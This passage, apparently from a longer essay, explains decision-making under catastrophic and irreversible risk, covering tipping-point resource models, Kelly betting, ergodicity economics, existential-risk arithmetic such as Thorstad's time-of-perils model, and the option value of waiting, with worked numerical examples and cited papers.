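Tsur and Zemel compare several versions of the problem in *Resource Exploitation, Biodiversity and Ecological Events*. In all of them, people use a resource that other species also need, such as the water in a lake. If everyone knows the level at which a species would die out, the best policy is to keep the resource above that level. As long as the loss is large enough to be worth avoiding, its size makes no difference, because it never happens.

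If the critical level is fixed but unknown, the lake's history matters, because any level the lake has already reached without harm must be safe. Only going lower is dangerous. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the critical depth is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100 metres, and that losing the species counts as a loss of 300. If the lake is at its lowest level so far, S metres, lowering it by another metre has a 1 in S chance of causing the loss. Suppose also that the benefit of permanently lowering it by that metre is (S − 20)/5. If there were no species to protect, the best depth would therefore be 20 metres.

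| Depth now | Benefit of the next metre | Expected loss from it | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 m | 12 | 3.75 | Lower the lake towards 50 m |
| 50 m | 6 | 6 | Stop |
| 40 m | 4 | 7.5 | Stay at 40 m |
| 10 m | −2 | 30 | Let the lake refill to 20 m |

Between 20 and 50 metres, the best policy is to keep the lake at its current level. Draining it further isn't worth the risk, and letting it refill would give up water without making anything safer. Two identical lakes can therefore have different best levels if people have already drained one further than the other.

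The best policy can still be quite dangerous. With these numbers, lowering the lake from 80 to 50 metres is worth it even though it has a 37.5% chance of killing off the species. If the loss counted as 1,200 instead of 300, the expected loss from lowering the lake one metre below 80 would be 15, against a benefit of 12, so the lake should stay at 80. The greater the possible loss, the stronger the case for never going beyond what people have already tried.

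This reasoning fails if the damage takes time to appear. *A Class of Singular Control Problems with Tipping Points* (Décamps, Gensbittel and colleagues, 2025) mentions models in which a system can cross its tipping point well before the catastrophe is visible. A level that has caused no harm so far may already be past the tipping point. Climate and ecosystems often respond slowly, so a few years without harm at a new level are weak evidence of safety.

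Décamps and colleagues add chance fluctuations, such as dry and wet years, to the search for an unknown edge. The decision-maker must then track both the current level of reserves and the lowest level so far. While reserves are above that record low, there is no immediate danger and nothing to learn about where the edge is. In many cases, the best policy is to let reserves build up to a certain buffer and use only the excess. The buffer is smaller than it would be if the edge were known to lie exactly at the record low, because an edge somewhere below that level is less of a threat.

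In other cases, the manager does best by drawing reserves down very quickly to find the tipping point. Cutting them to the target level all at once might overshoot that point and waste reserves that would be valuable afterward, so the manager should extract very fast but gradually, ready to stop as soon as the system tips. Because faster is always slightly better, there is, strictly speaking, no best policy. This search makes sense only because life after the tipping point still has some value and the remaining reserves are useful there, so nobody should search for the tipping point this way when crossing it means extinction.

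### Risks that depend on one's own actions

Many catastrophes have no fixed threshold. A drought or a disease can strike at any time, and a low stock of fish may only make a collapse more likely. A stock level that was safe last year can be fatal this year, so Tsur and Zemel find a single best level instead of a range of levels where the best policy is to leave the stock unchanged. If a lower stock raises the danger, the threat of losing the species is a reason to keep a larger stock. If the danger is the same at every level, the threat doesn't change the best level, however bad the loss would be, because conservation does nothing to prevent it.

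That result assumes the resource survives the event. *Optimal Management with Potential Regime Shifts* (Polasky, de Zeeuw and Wagener, 2010) also considers events that destroy it. The paper starts from a standard rule in resource economics. A fish left in the sea adds to future growth, while the money from a fish sold today earns interest, so one should fish until an extra tonne in the sea grows at the interest rate r. If G(s) is the yearly growth of a stock s, this means G′(s) = r.

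Now suppose there is a constant yearly hazard λ of an event that kills all the fish. Fish left in the sea may be lost before anyone can sell them, so they need to grow faster to be worth leaving. The rule becomes

G′(s) = r + λ

The hazard acts just like a higher discount rate, and nobody gains by holding back the harvest. A small stock grows faster in proportion to its size, so the higher rate means keeping fewer fish. A forest owner who fears a fire has the same reason to cut the trees early.

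If the hazard λ(s) is lower when there are more fish, there is another term:

G′(s) = r + λ(s) + λ′(s) G(s) / (r + λ(s))

Here λ′(s) is the amount by which an extra tonne of fish changes the hazard. It is negative, so the last term favours a larger stock. The result depends on whether this effect outweighs the incentive to sell the fish before they die.

If the event only slows the growth of the fish and leaves the existing ones alive, that urge disappears. A constant hazard then does not change the best stock before the event, and a hazard that falls as the stock rises always favours caution.

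The table shows how large these effects are in the earlier fishery, where the sea holds up to 1,000 tonnes and a small stock grows by 40% a year. The interest rate is assumed to be 5%. In the cases where growth slows, the sea can hold only 750 tonnes after the event.

| Threat | Yearly hazard | Best stock before the event (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 438 |
| All the fish die | 5% at any stock | 375 |
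| All the fish die | From 6% in an empty sea to 4% in a full one | 396 |
| All the fish die | From 10% in an empty sea to 0% in a full one | 500 |
| Growth slows | 5% at any stock | 438 |
| Growth slows | From 10% in an empty sea to 0% in a full one | 460 |

All of these hazards are 5% a year at a stock of 500 tonnes. When the event would kill all the fish, the best stock still ranges from 375 to 500 tonnes, depending on how much the fishers can reduce the danger. They therefore can't decide whether to fish less just from knowing that a catastrophe is likely.

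Extinction most resembles the cases in which all the fish die, and for those cases theory gives no general answer. Someone who expects the world to end next year whatever they do has a good reason to spend their savings. If their own choices make the end more or less likely, they also have a reason to be careful. Saving is different from preventing a disaster, but in the fishery, leaving fish uncaught does both. A fund for deflecting asteroids lowers the hazard without leaving a valuable stock exposed to it, so the argument for using resources sooner applies to it less directly.

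The finding that the risk of slower growth calls for caution is also less secure than it first appeared. Polasky and colleagues assume that the price of fish stays the same however large the catch, which makes the equations much easier to solve. Ren (2014), a doctoral thesis supervised by Polasky, shows that aggressive harvesting can be best under reasonable conditions even when the event would only slow growth. According to *Renewable Natural Resources, Regime Shift and Hysteresis* (2025), either caution or aggression can also be right in several later models that drop the fixed-price assumption. It also describes a model in which the extra weight people give to the present completely outweighs the motive for caution.

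### When several players can cause the loss

So far, one person has made all the decisions. In *Sustainable Exploitation Equilibria for Dynamic Games with Irreversible Failure*, Kirk (2025) studies a stronger party that extracts value from a weaker one. In Kirk's example, a powerful country demands tribute from a client state. The client can't leave, but it chooses how much effort to put into governing. Too much pressure could make the client state collapse, ending the tribute.

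Kirk looks at equilibria, in which neither side can do better by changing its own strategy alone, and in which each side's choices depend only on the current state of affairs. Payoffs in each period have an upper and a lower limit. Kirk proves that the client state survives in every such equilibrium if three conditions hold:

- The stronger party always has a safe action, one that is certain to preserve the client once the client has responded to it.
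- Every other action has at least some minimum probability p of causing collapse.
- Collapse costs the stronger party more than a certain finite amount.

The proof is that if the penalty is large enough, the expected loss from even the smallest possible chance of collapse is greater than anything the stronger party could gain by taking that risk. Suppose its payoff per period is between −1 and 1, the discount factor is 0.95 and p is 10%. Apart from the penalty, its total discounted payoff is between −20 and 20, so it can gain at most 40 by risking collapse. A penalty above 400 is then always enough, since a 10% chance of it is an expected loss of more than 40.

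If collapse only ended the relationship, the stronger party would lose at most 20, the value of receiving 1 forever. That loss might be enough to deter it, but this calculation guarantees deterrence only if collapse also brings some further harm, such as a war or a wave of refugees, to the party that decides how hard to push.

The assumption of a minimum probability p is even more important. If the stronger party can adjust its demands to make the chance of collapse as small as it likes, no finite penalty rules out every risk, just as q* is above zero for any finite loss in the single gamble. Kirk's theorem therefore applies best when every unsafe action is substantially dangerous, but many real risks can be made arbitrarily small.

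There may be no safe action when several players can each ruin the system. Suppose two fleets share a fishery and either could wipe out the stock alone. If one fleet expects the other to do so this year, it can't save the fish, and any it leaves will go to its rival. Both fleets may then race to catch everything, even though each would prefer a fishery that lasts.

Survival also doesn't mean that the weaker party does well. Kirk finds that if unrestrained extraction would destroy the client state, the stronger party stops just short of that point, leaving the client under the greatest pressure it can bear. The theorem assumes that a perfectly safe action is available even at the edge. Real governments rarely have one, so a small mistake or an unlucky year could cause the collapse.

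### What these models leave out

Most of these models describe the situation with one number, such as points, budget or tonnes of fish, so it is obvious which direction leads away from the edge. When there are several numbers to track, moving away from one danger may bring another closer. A pilot who climbs to avoid a mountain uses up fuel, and can't follow the advice to "play safe near the edge" without first deciding whether the mountain or running out of fuel is the greater danger.

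The same problem arises when a society faces several separate catastrophes. Tsur and Zemel, in *Coping with multiple catastrophic threats*, take up an argument by the economists Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck that studying one threat in isolation can be misleading. Suppose a society could eliminate a catastrophe with a yearly hazard of 1%. If the only other threat also has a hazard of 1%, eliminating the first raises the society's expected survival from about 50 years to 100. If the other threat has a hazard of 10%, eliminating the first adds less than a year. The value of removing one threat therefore depends on the hazards that remain.

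V and H are also harder to agree on than points or fish. Someone who values the future at 20 should accept a risk of up to 20% for a gain of 5, while someone who values it at 85 should accept no more than 5.6%. Both can apply the formula correctly and still disagree about whether to go ahead. A ruler with few years left might value the future at only 10, and accept a one in three chance of disaster for the same gain, even though everyone else would lose far more.

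The probabilities are usually estimates. For a single gamble, uncertainty about q is harmless in itself. If the risk is equally likely to be 2% or 10%, one can treat it as 6%, which is below the limit of 7.1% for someone in Sound. Errors in judging the risk are more of a problem, even if they cancel out on average. Suppose someone in Sound is offered many gambles over the years, each with a true risk of 10%, and judges half of them to be 5% and the other half 15%. They will accept the first half and refuse the second, and every gamble they accept will have an expected loss of 2. Someone whose estimates are this rough should accept a gamble only if the estimated risk is well below q*.

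## Small risks taken again and again

A 1% chance of ruin can be well worth taking once, but someone who takes it 100 times has only about a 37% chance of avoiding ruin (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37). After 500 times, the chance is below 1%.

When a small risk is repeated, the total risk is roughly the risk per period times the number of periods, as long as that total is small. If a car journey has a one in ten million chance of killing the driver, 50,000 journeys in a lifetime add up to about 0.5%, which most people would accept. For a species to last for geological ages, it must survive far more repeats. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* gives the example of a 0.001% risk of extinction per thousand years, which leaves only a 0.0045% chance of lasting a billion years.

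### Existential security

A risk can be taken repeatedly without making ruin nearly certain if it shrinks fast enough. If the risk is 1% in the first period and halves in each later one, the risks sum to 2%, and the total chance of ruin stays just below that however many periods pass. In general, the chance of surviving forever is above zero only if the risks in all future periods add up to a finite number.

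Ruin is still certain eventually if the hazard falls too slowly. For example, if the hazard is 1% in the first period, half of 1% in the second, a third of 1% in the third and so on, ruin is eventually certain because the sum of the hazards grows without limit. But the chance of ruin would take about 10^30 periods to reach 50%, so eventual certainty can matter very little in practice.

Ord calls the safe condition existential security, "a place where existential risk is low and stays low". *What is existential security* quotes his arithmetic from *The Precipice*. At a steady risk of 1% per century, humanity would last another 100 centuries on average, only 5% of the time it has already existed. If the risk instead fell by a tenth each century, humanity would have a better than 90% chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe. Ord therefore describes risk as a budget for the whole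 future, which each generation partly uses up.

Ord gives reasons to doubt that this would require ever greater effort. An institution that manages risk well protects later centuries too, and there may be a limited number of dangerous technologies to discover. *What is existential security* adds that the risk needn't keep falling if it is already tiny. A constant risk of 1 in 100 trillion a year would add up to only about 1% over a trillion years.

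Ord reasons that natural risks to humanity must be below about 1 in 1,000 per century, since humans have survived for some 2,000 centuries. If the risk were 1% per century, the chance of lasting that long would have been about two in a billion. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because only survivors can look back. It is also little help in estimating the risks from nuclear weapons or engineered pandemics, which are too recent.

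### Double or nothing with the Earth

In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism* (2022), the economist Tyler Cowen offered Bankman-Fried, who then ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, a hypothetical bet with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth elsewhere and a 49% chance of making everything disappear. Bankman-Fried was willing to play, provided the second Earth really doubled the value, since people might have settled that planet anyway. Cowen asked whether playing repeatedly wouldn't end in nonexistence. Bankman-Fried replied that it might instead lead to "an enormously valuable existence".

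By the formula for a single gamble, a chance to double everything justifies any risk below 50%, so every round is worth playing. Each round raises the expected number of Earths by 2%. After ten rounds the expected number is up 22%, but the chance that anything is left is 0.12%. The expected number is high only because a player who wins all ten rounds has 1,024 Earths.

One more round always raises the expected value, so there is no best time to stop. But someone who never stops is certain to lose everything. The bet resembles the St Petersburg paradox, which Nicolas Bernoulli proposed in 1713. In a common version, a prize doubles each time a coin lands heads, until the first tails. The expected value is infinite, but hardly anyone would pay much to play.

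Someone could still accept the bet. If 1,000 separate civilisations each played ten rounds, on average about one would survive, with 1,024 Earths, and there would be 22% more Earths in total. Someone who cares only about the total, and knows that many others are making independent bets, has a good reason to play. That reason does not apply if there is only one civilisation. Anyone who accepts the bet must also choose when to stop, and maximising expected value provides no stopping point unless there is a limit to how far value can grow.

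Setting such a limit, or bounding utility, is another response, but a distant limit gives little protection. If no future could be worth more than 100 times today's world, someone maximising expected value would still play six rounds, with a 1.8% chance of surviving all six. They would stop at 64 Earths, because another win could add at most 36.

Someone who thinks a second Earth would add less than about 96% as much value as the first would refuse even the first round. Refusing on these grounds doesn't require a limit on utility, but better odds or a larger prize could make the bet attractive again. A strict limit stops the value of the prizes from growing without end. However, someone close to the limit would give up billions of additional happy lives to avoid a tiny risk to what already exists.

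The remaining response is to reject expected value as the thing to maximise. The best-known alternative comes from gambling with money.

### The Kelly criterion

A gambler who can choose how much to stake can bet at the same 51% odds without going broke. In 1956, John Kelly proposed choosing the stake that makes wealth grow fastest in the long run. *Optimal Betting* (2025) describes this as staking a fixed fraction of current wealth on each bet.

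If a gambler stakes a fraction f on an even-money bet, a win multiplies their wealth by 1 + f and a loss by 1 − f. Logarithms turn this repeated multiplication into addition, so the long-run growth rate is an average of logarithms:

g(f) = p ln(1 + f) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f)

Here p is the chance of winning. The growth rate is highest when f = 2p − 1, which is 2% when p is 51%. The table shows what happens to $100 over 1,000 rounds. The median is the result that half of gamblers would equal or beat.

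| Stake each round | Average result | Median result |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $122 | $116 |
| 2% | $149 | $122 |
| 4% | $222 | $100 |
| 10% | $737 | $5 |
| 100% | $40 billion | $0 |

The average rises with the stake, but the median is highest at a stake of 2%. *On Kelly Betting* (2017) points out that maximising expected wealth means staking everything, however small the advantage. The $40 billion average from doing so comes entirely from the chance of winning all 1,000 rounds, which is less than one in 10^292.

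*Risk-Constrained Kelly Gambling* (2016) gives the main argument for Kelly's rule. With probability one, the Kelly gambler eventually becomes any number of times richer than someone who keeps betting differently. But at these odds, it takes about 27,000 rounds before a Kelly gambler has a 95% chance of being ahead of someone who never bet.

*Optimal Betting* also calls the strategy rather aggressive. A Kelly gambler has about a 50% chance of losing half their starting money at some point. Staking 1% instead of 2% reduces that chance to about one in eight and keeps three-quarters of the growth. *Extreme risk neutrality isn't always wrong* suggests that most people prefer between a fifth and a half of the Kelly stake.

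The economist Paul Samuelson accepted the mathematics but denied that it gives a general rule for rational choice, as *A resource theory of gambling* (2025) explains. According to *Growth Optimal Investment and Pricing of Derivatives*, Samuelson and Robert Merton showed that the fastest-growing strategy generally maximises expected utility only if utility is logarithmic. Someone who values every dollar equally, for example, would maximise expected utility by staking everything.

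*Growth Optimal Investment and Pricing of Derivatives* replies that the counterexamples depend on outcomes whose probability shrinks towards zero. A person who follows some other utility function will almost surely end up with less utility by their own measure. That is true, but it doesn't refute Samuelson, because someone who cares enough about the tiny chance of an enormous win can accept that they will almost surely end up with less.

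Kelly's rule is also hard to apply to Cowen's bet, because nobody can stake 2% of the Earth's survival. When the only possible stake is everything, the rule requires refusing even if the chance of losing is one in a trillion, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Taken literally, it would forbid anyone from driving to a party, since the drive carries a small risk of death. The rule is more useful as a reason to avoid putting everything at stake in the same bet.

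### Ergodicity economics and its critics

The physicist Ole Peters and his collaborators think the difference between average and typical results exposes a mistake in economic theory. *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (Peters and Adamou, 2018) illustrates this with a coin toss that raises a gambler's wealth by 50% on heads and lowers it by 40% on tails. Average wealth grows by 5% per toss. But one head and one tail multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so in the long run each gambler loses about 5% per toss. If many people start with $100 and toss 100 times, their average wealth is about $13,000, the median is about 50 cents, and only 14% end up ahead.

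A quantity is ergodic, in Peters and Adamou's sense, if its average over many parallel cases equals its average over time in a single case. Wealth in this game isn't ergodic, so a gambler can learn little from its expected value about what will happen to them. Proponents of ergodicity economics therefore propose that people should maximise how fast their own wealth grows over time.

The right calculation depends on whether each repeat of a gamble changes wealth by a fixed sum or in proportion to its size, a distinction Peters and Gell-Mann (2014) draw in *Evaluating gambles using dynamics*. If each toss won $50 or lost $40 whatever the gambler owned, the gambler would gain an average of $5 per toss in the long run, and expected value would be a good guide. If each toss multiplies wealth, the right average is of the change in the logarithm of wealth. The logarithm then follows from how wealth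 changes rather than from the gambler's taste for risk. Peters and Adamou extend this to other patterns of growth, and predict that people's apparent attitude to risk will change when the pattern does.

*Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a standard learning program that plays a version of this game and can choose how much to stake. The program learned policies that were less harmful than staking everything, but it still ended up with less than it started with. If it had staked a quarter of its wealth each time, its wealth would have grown by about 0.6% per toss.

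Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*, reply that Peters has misunderstood expected utility. It ranks probability distributions, including those of a choice someone makes only once. It doesn't require anyone to receive the average, and it doesn't assume that averages over cases equal averages over time.

They also give an example in which choosing the option with the higher average growth rate seems wrong. Someone with $10,000 faces three rounds. In process A, each round divides their wealth by 1,000 for certain, leaving less than a cent. In process B, each round multiplies their wealth by 10, except for a 1 in 10,000 chance of dividing it by 10^200,000. More than 99.9% of the time, process B ends with $10 million, and virtually everyone would choose it. Yet A has the higher average growth rate, because the rare loss in B is so large.

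Over 100,000 rounds, the rare loss in B would almost certainly happen, so Peters can fairly answer that three rounds are not the long run. But many real choices are closer to three rounds than to 100,000, and the growth rate doesn't show which kind of choice one faces. Peters and Gell-Mann say that their methods are not meant for a bet after which the player dies. A gamble with extinction is similar, since no rounds follow a loss.

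*'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience* (2023) interprets the theory as advising people to maximise the growth rate, as Kelly proposed. On that reading, Samuelson's objection applies to the theory too. The theory's useful point is that an average over many people can poorly describe what repeated risks will do to one of them. Expected utility can already account for this if one applies it to the whole sequence of bets instead of to each bet separately.

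### Precaution against ruin

The writer Nassim Taleb and four co-authors drew a stricter conclusion about repeated risks in a 2014 paper on the precautionary principle. They accept the usual weighing of costs and benefits for local harm, which the rest of the system can survive. But when an action could cause ruin that spreads through the whole system, they want those who propose it to show that it is safe, even if nobody has evidence of danger. They reason that repeated exposure to even a tiny risk of ruin eventually makes ruin almost certain.

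They applied the principle to genetically modified crops, which they thought could spread harm globally, but not to nuclear power, whose accidents they considered more local. People who accept the principle could still reject their judgement about crops, since it depends on biology as well as probability.

The argument from repetition works only if the exposures continue and the risk doesn't fall quickly enough. If people take a one-in-a-million risk once a year for 1,000 years, the total risk is only about 0.1%. A risk taken only once doesn't accumulate. The argument is therefore strongest against a policy of accepting every small risk of ruin, and weaker against any particular risk.

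Precaution can also carry a risk of ruin. Without a way to deflect large asteroids, humanity faces a small risk of impact every century. But *High risk, low reward* reports that some researchers who worry about extinction oppose developing deflection technology, because people could also use it to send asteroids towards Earth. A rule against every action with any chance of ruin would forbid both building the technology and refusing to build it. Choosing between them requires comparing the two risks, including how long each would last.

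### Why high lasting risk makes each rescue worth less

The philosopher Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, uses a model by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski to show that reducing the danger to humanity is not always more valuable when the danger is greater.

Suppose each century that humanity survives is worth v, the risk of extinction is r in every century, and nothing after extinction has any value. The chance of surviving i centuries is (1 − r)^i, so the expected value of the future is

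v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth 4v. At 0.1%, it is worth 999v.

If someone removes all of this century's risk but none of the later risk, humanity is certain to receive v this century and then faces the same future as before. The total becomes

v + v(1 − r)/r = v/r

The gain is exactly v, whatever r is. When r is 20%, the value of the future rises from 4v to 5v, and when r is 0.1%, it rises from 999v to 1,000v. A higher risk makes the rescue more likely to matter but leaves less to save. The rescue makes a difference with probability r, and what it saves is worth v/r, so the expected gain is r × v/r = v.

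Halving this century's risk is likewise worth half of v, whether the risk falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. But a reduction of a fixed number of percentage points is worth less when the lasting risk is higher. Removing one percentage point is worth 0.05v when the lasting risk is 20%, and 0.5v when it is 2%.

A gain of v is still very large. With eight billion people alive, a century contains 800 billion years of human life, so even a 1% cut in this century's risk would be worth eight billion years of life. Thorstad disputes the claim that reducing existential risk is astronomically more valuable than anything else. A cut of one part in a trillion, for example, would be worth less than one year of one person's life, and lifting several people out of poverty could easily do more good.

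Reducing the risk for longer helps less than one might expect. Removing it for N centuries is worth N times v. Halving a 20% risk in every future century raises the expected value of the future from 4v to 9v, and even cutting it by 90% permanently raises that value only to 49v.

Later centuries might be more valuable than this one, with more people living better lives. If a century's value grows in proportion to its distance from now, removing this century's risk is worth v/r, which is 5v at a 20% risk and 500v at 0.2%. If value grows with the square of time, it is worth 45v and about 500,000v. Growth makes removing this century's risk worth more in every case, but it also makes a high lasting risk a greater disadvantage, because extinction is likely to come before the most valuable centuries.

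The assumption that risk will stay high is open to challenge. *Extinction risk and longtermism* mentions the economist Nicholas Stern's estimate of 0.1% a year, or nearly 10% a century. Another economist, Yew-Kwang Ng, thought this at least ten times too high. If both views are equally credible, most of humanity's expected remaining time comes from the possibility that the lower estimate is right. Removing a percentage point of danger now is more valuable if the lasting risk is lower.

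### The time of perils

Thorstad's result changes if the danger is temporary. The simple model uses the same r for this century and for all later ones, though the two have opposite effects. If only this century is dangerous, with a risk of r, and every later century has a risk of s, removing this century's risk is worth

v × r/s

If r is 20% and s is 0.1%, the rescue is worth 200v instead of v. Its value is greater when the risk is high now and low later.

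The view that risk is high now but will soon be low is called the time of perils hypothesis, after a phrase of the astronomer Carl Sagan. If the dangerous period lasts N centuries, counting this one, Thorstad's formula for the gain is

v[1 − (1 − r)^N] + r(1 − r)^(N−1) × v(1 − s)/s

The first part is the value gained during the dangerous period, which is never more than v. The second is the value of being more likely to reach the safe period. The table shows the total in units of v, assuming a risk of 20% per century until the danger ends.

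| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 1 century | 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20 | 16 | 3.6 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| 0.1% | 200 | 160 | 28 | 3.9 | 1.0 |
| 0.01% | 2,000 | 1,600 | 269 | 30 | 1.0 |

The hypothesis therefore has to make the strong claim that risk will fall soon and to a very low level. *High risk, low reward* compares someone who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend with someone who has the same daily chance for a year. The first person should do a great deal to stay alive until Monday, but the second will almost certainly die within the year whatever happens today, and might do better to enjoy the day.

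One argument for a quick fall in risk is that humanity may become wiser. Ord hopes that civilisation will develop virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad thinks this is too vague to support a large drop in risk, and tries to make it more specific. China and India each have more than 15% of the world's population, so if either started to care about everyone, the number of people it wanted to protect would rise less than sevenfold. Thorstad considers even a twentyfold rise far too small to produce such a drop. But this calculation may underestimate the effect of unity, since a world without rival armies would also have less reason to build dangerous weapons.

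Settling other planets would protect humanity against asteroids and volcanoes. But Ord puts the total natural risk over the next century at about 1 in 10,000, compared with one in six for all existential risk. Colonies on Mars might offer little protection against a hostile AI or an engineered disease that travellers could carry. Settlements around distant stars would be safer, but they are probably many centuries away. Another argument, from economics, is that richer societies will spend more on safety. Thorstad considers this argument among the best but not strong enough.

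*High risk, low reward* explicitly sets aside the argument that advanced AI could end the dangerous period by managing all other risks. When Harris (2023) condensed the paper for an online forum in *Summary*, a reader called Larks objected that this argument is the main reason most people believe in a time of perils. Another reader, titotal, thought it wishful thinking to expect AI to keep every risk near zero forever. The paper rebuts three other arguments for the time of perils hypothesis, but leaving this one unanswered means it hasn't shown that the hypothesis is false.

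In the same discussion, Wei Dai argued that risk should fall once there is little left to invent, because civilisation could then build defences against every known danger without new technology taking it by surprise. A steady 10% risk per century would require a threat that nobody could defend against, or one whose defence was too expensive for anyone to provide. Wei Dai put the chance of such a threat at perhaps 20%. The argument makes it plausible that risk will eventually fall, but it doesn't show that this will happen within a few centuries. It also assumes that civilisation will build and maintain the defences.

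The hypothesis can affect decisions even if it is unlikely to be true. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the danger lasts two centuries and then falls to 0.01% per century, and a 90% chance that it stays at 20% per century forever. Removing this century's risk is then worth about 161v on average, almost all of it from the 10% possibility. If the probability of that possibility is only 1 in 10,000, the average is about 1.2v. As with Tarsney's cancelling events, the case for protecting the distant future can depend mostly on the chance that later dangers are rare.

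We can't tell from history what that chance is. Existential risk was apparently low for most of humanity's past, so someone who thinks it is now 20% already believes it can change a lot. The risk might stay high because people keep inventing weapons and rarely forget how to make them, or it might fall because people learn to control those weapons. Even an accurate estimate of this century's total risk wouldn't tell us how much there is to save. The most useful evidence would be about particular dangers, such as whether defences against engineered diseases can improve faster than the diseases do.

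## What it is worth to wait before an irreversible step

Evidence about a danger is most useful if it arrives before people commit themselves. Arrow and Fisher showed in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) that an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits makes an irreversible step look better than it is, because it ignores what people could learn by waiting. Claude Henry reached a similar conclusion the same year, and economists call their finding the irreversibility effect.

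### Finding out first

Suppose the owner of a wild valley can build a dam worth 10 that would permanently destroy the valley. Leaving the valley wild is worth 16 if a rare plant there contains a useful drug and 0 if it doesn't, and the two outcomes are equally likely. If the owner has to decide today, the dam is the better choice, since 10 is more than the wild valley's average value of 8.

Now suppose a study will settle the question within a year. If the plant is useless, the owner builds the dam and gets 10. If it is valuable, the owner leaves the valley alone and gets 16. Waiting is therefore worth 13 on average, so the owner should wait if doing so costs less than 3.

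The owner doesn't have to dislike risk for this to be true. The 13 is a plain average, and it is higher than 10 because the owner can fit the choice to the facts. If X is the value of the wild valley, then

E[max(10, X)] ≥ max(10, E[X])

The left side is the average result of choosing after learning X, and the right side is the best result from choosing on the average alone. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, shows that an inequality of this form always holds. He admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, used the average and ignored the difference.

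*Uncertainty, Information, and Irreversible Investments* (Graham-Tomasi, 1985) describes the correction as a "shadow tax" on development. The owner would regret building the dam only if the plant proved valuable, in which case the loss would be 6. The chance of that is one half, so the expected regret is 3. An owner who forgot about the study would still make the right decision if building this year carried a tax of 3.

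### Two kinds of option value

Waiting is worth 13 with the study and 10 without it. The difference of 3 is the quasi-option value, which Traeger's *What's the Option?* (2013) defines as the value of learning, given that one waits.

The economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, who compared investments with financial options, defined a different quantity, the extra value of being able to act now or later, compared with having to act now or never. The two quantities differ when waiting causes a loss. Suppose the dam would also prevent some flood damage this year. An owner who waits bears that damage whatever the study finds.

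| Flood damage this year | Build now | Wait for the study | Quasi-option value | Dixit-Pindyck value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 13 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 10 | 12 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 10 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

In the last row, learning is still worth 3 to an owner who waits, but the owner shouldn't wait. So a positive quasi-option value is not enough to justify delay, but a positive Dixit-Pindyck value is. Traeger credits a 2005 paper by Mensink and Requate with showing that the two values are not equivalent, contrary to what Fisher had argued.

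To decide by the quasi-option value, one also needs what Traeger calls the simple option value, which is the value of being able to act later even if one learns nothing. In the example it is 2, because a dam built next year is worth 10 and a wild valley is worth 8 on average. The owner should build now only if building now beats never building by more than the sum of the two values, which is 5. With flood damage of 4, never building is worth 4 on average and building now beats it by 6, so the owner should build now.

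Discounting also reduces the value of waiting. In one of Traeger's examples, an investment of 1 returns either 4 or nothing, with equal chance. Investing now gains 1 on average. An investor who waits one period to learn the return, and invests only if it is 4, gains an average of 1.5 one period later. With a discount factor of 0.95, that gain is worth about 1.43 today, so waiting is better. If the factor is below two-thirds, investing immediately is better.

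### When there is no reason to wait

Waiting for information helps only if the information could change the decision. If the wild valley were worth either 7 or 9, its average would still be 8, but the dam would be better in both cases and the study would be useless. Evidence can also be too weak to change the decision. If the study gives the right answer 80% of the time, a favourable result makes the wild valley worth 12.8 on average, and waiting is worth 11.4. If it is right only 60% of the time, even a favourable result raises the valley's average value only to 9.6, so the owner would build the dam anyway and the study is worth nothing.

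Waiting for a study is also worthwhile only if the study finishes soon enough. If flood damage is 1 a year and the study takes five years, the damage during the wait exceeds what waiting can gain.

Sometimes doing nothing is the irreversible step, because damage in nature can become permanent while we wait. Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, discuss lakes that fill with algae because of sewage. If the pollution goes on too long, the trout may never return, even in clean water, because another fish has taken their place. A study that later showed the trout were valuable would then come too late. Treating the sewage now keeps both options open, since the town can stop treatment if the trout turn out not to matter.

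The step must also be harder to undo than to delay. Suppose the owner could remove the dam next year and restore the valley at a cost of 4. Building now and removing the dam if the plant proves valuable would be worth 11 on average, since the owner would pay the 4 only half the time. Waiting is better if a year's flood damage is 1, but building now is better if it is 2.5. With a removal cost of 6 or more, the owner would never remove the dam, so it would in practice be permanent.

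All of this assumes that the information arrives whatever the owner does. If the only way to learn is to develop a small part of the valley, the owner learns nothing by waiting, and a trial may be better as long as the owner could recover from its failure.

### When precaution is hard to undo

Precautions can also be irreversible. A power company that installs a filter on its chimneys can't get the money back if the smoke proves harmless. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, points out that environmental policy usually involves both lasting damage and unrecoverable spending. The damage is a reason to act sooner than an ordinary cost-benefit analysis recommends, and the spending is a reason to act later.

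Suppose the filter costs 10, and the unfiltered smoke is equally likely to do damage worth 0 or 24. Installing the filter now gains 2 on average. If the company will learn next year whether the smoke is harmful, it could wait and install the filter only if it is. Waiting would gain 7 on average if the smoke did no damage in the meantime. But if D of the 24 is done during that year, the gain is 7 − D/2. The company should install the filter now if D is more than 10, and wait if it is less.

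Pindyck also studies a case in which people never learn the full truth. The harm done by each tonne of a pollutant drifts randomly up and down, and ending the emissions has a cost that nobody can recover. An ordinary analysis recommends ending them as soon as the expected benefit equals the cost. Pindyck finds that it is best to wait until the benefit is γ/(γ − 1) times the cost, where γ is the positive solution of

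½σ²γ(γ − 1) + αγ − r = 0

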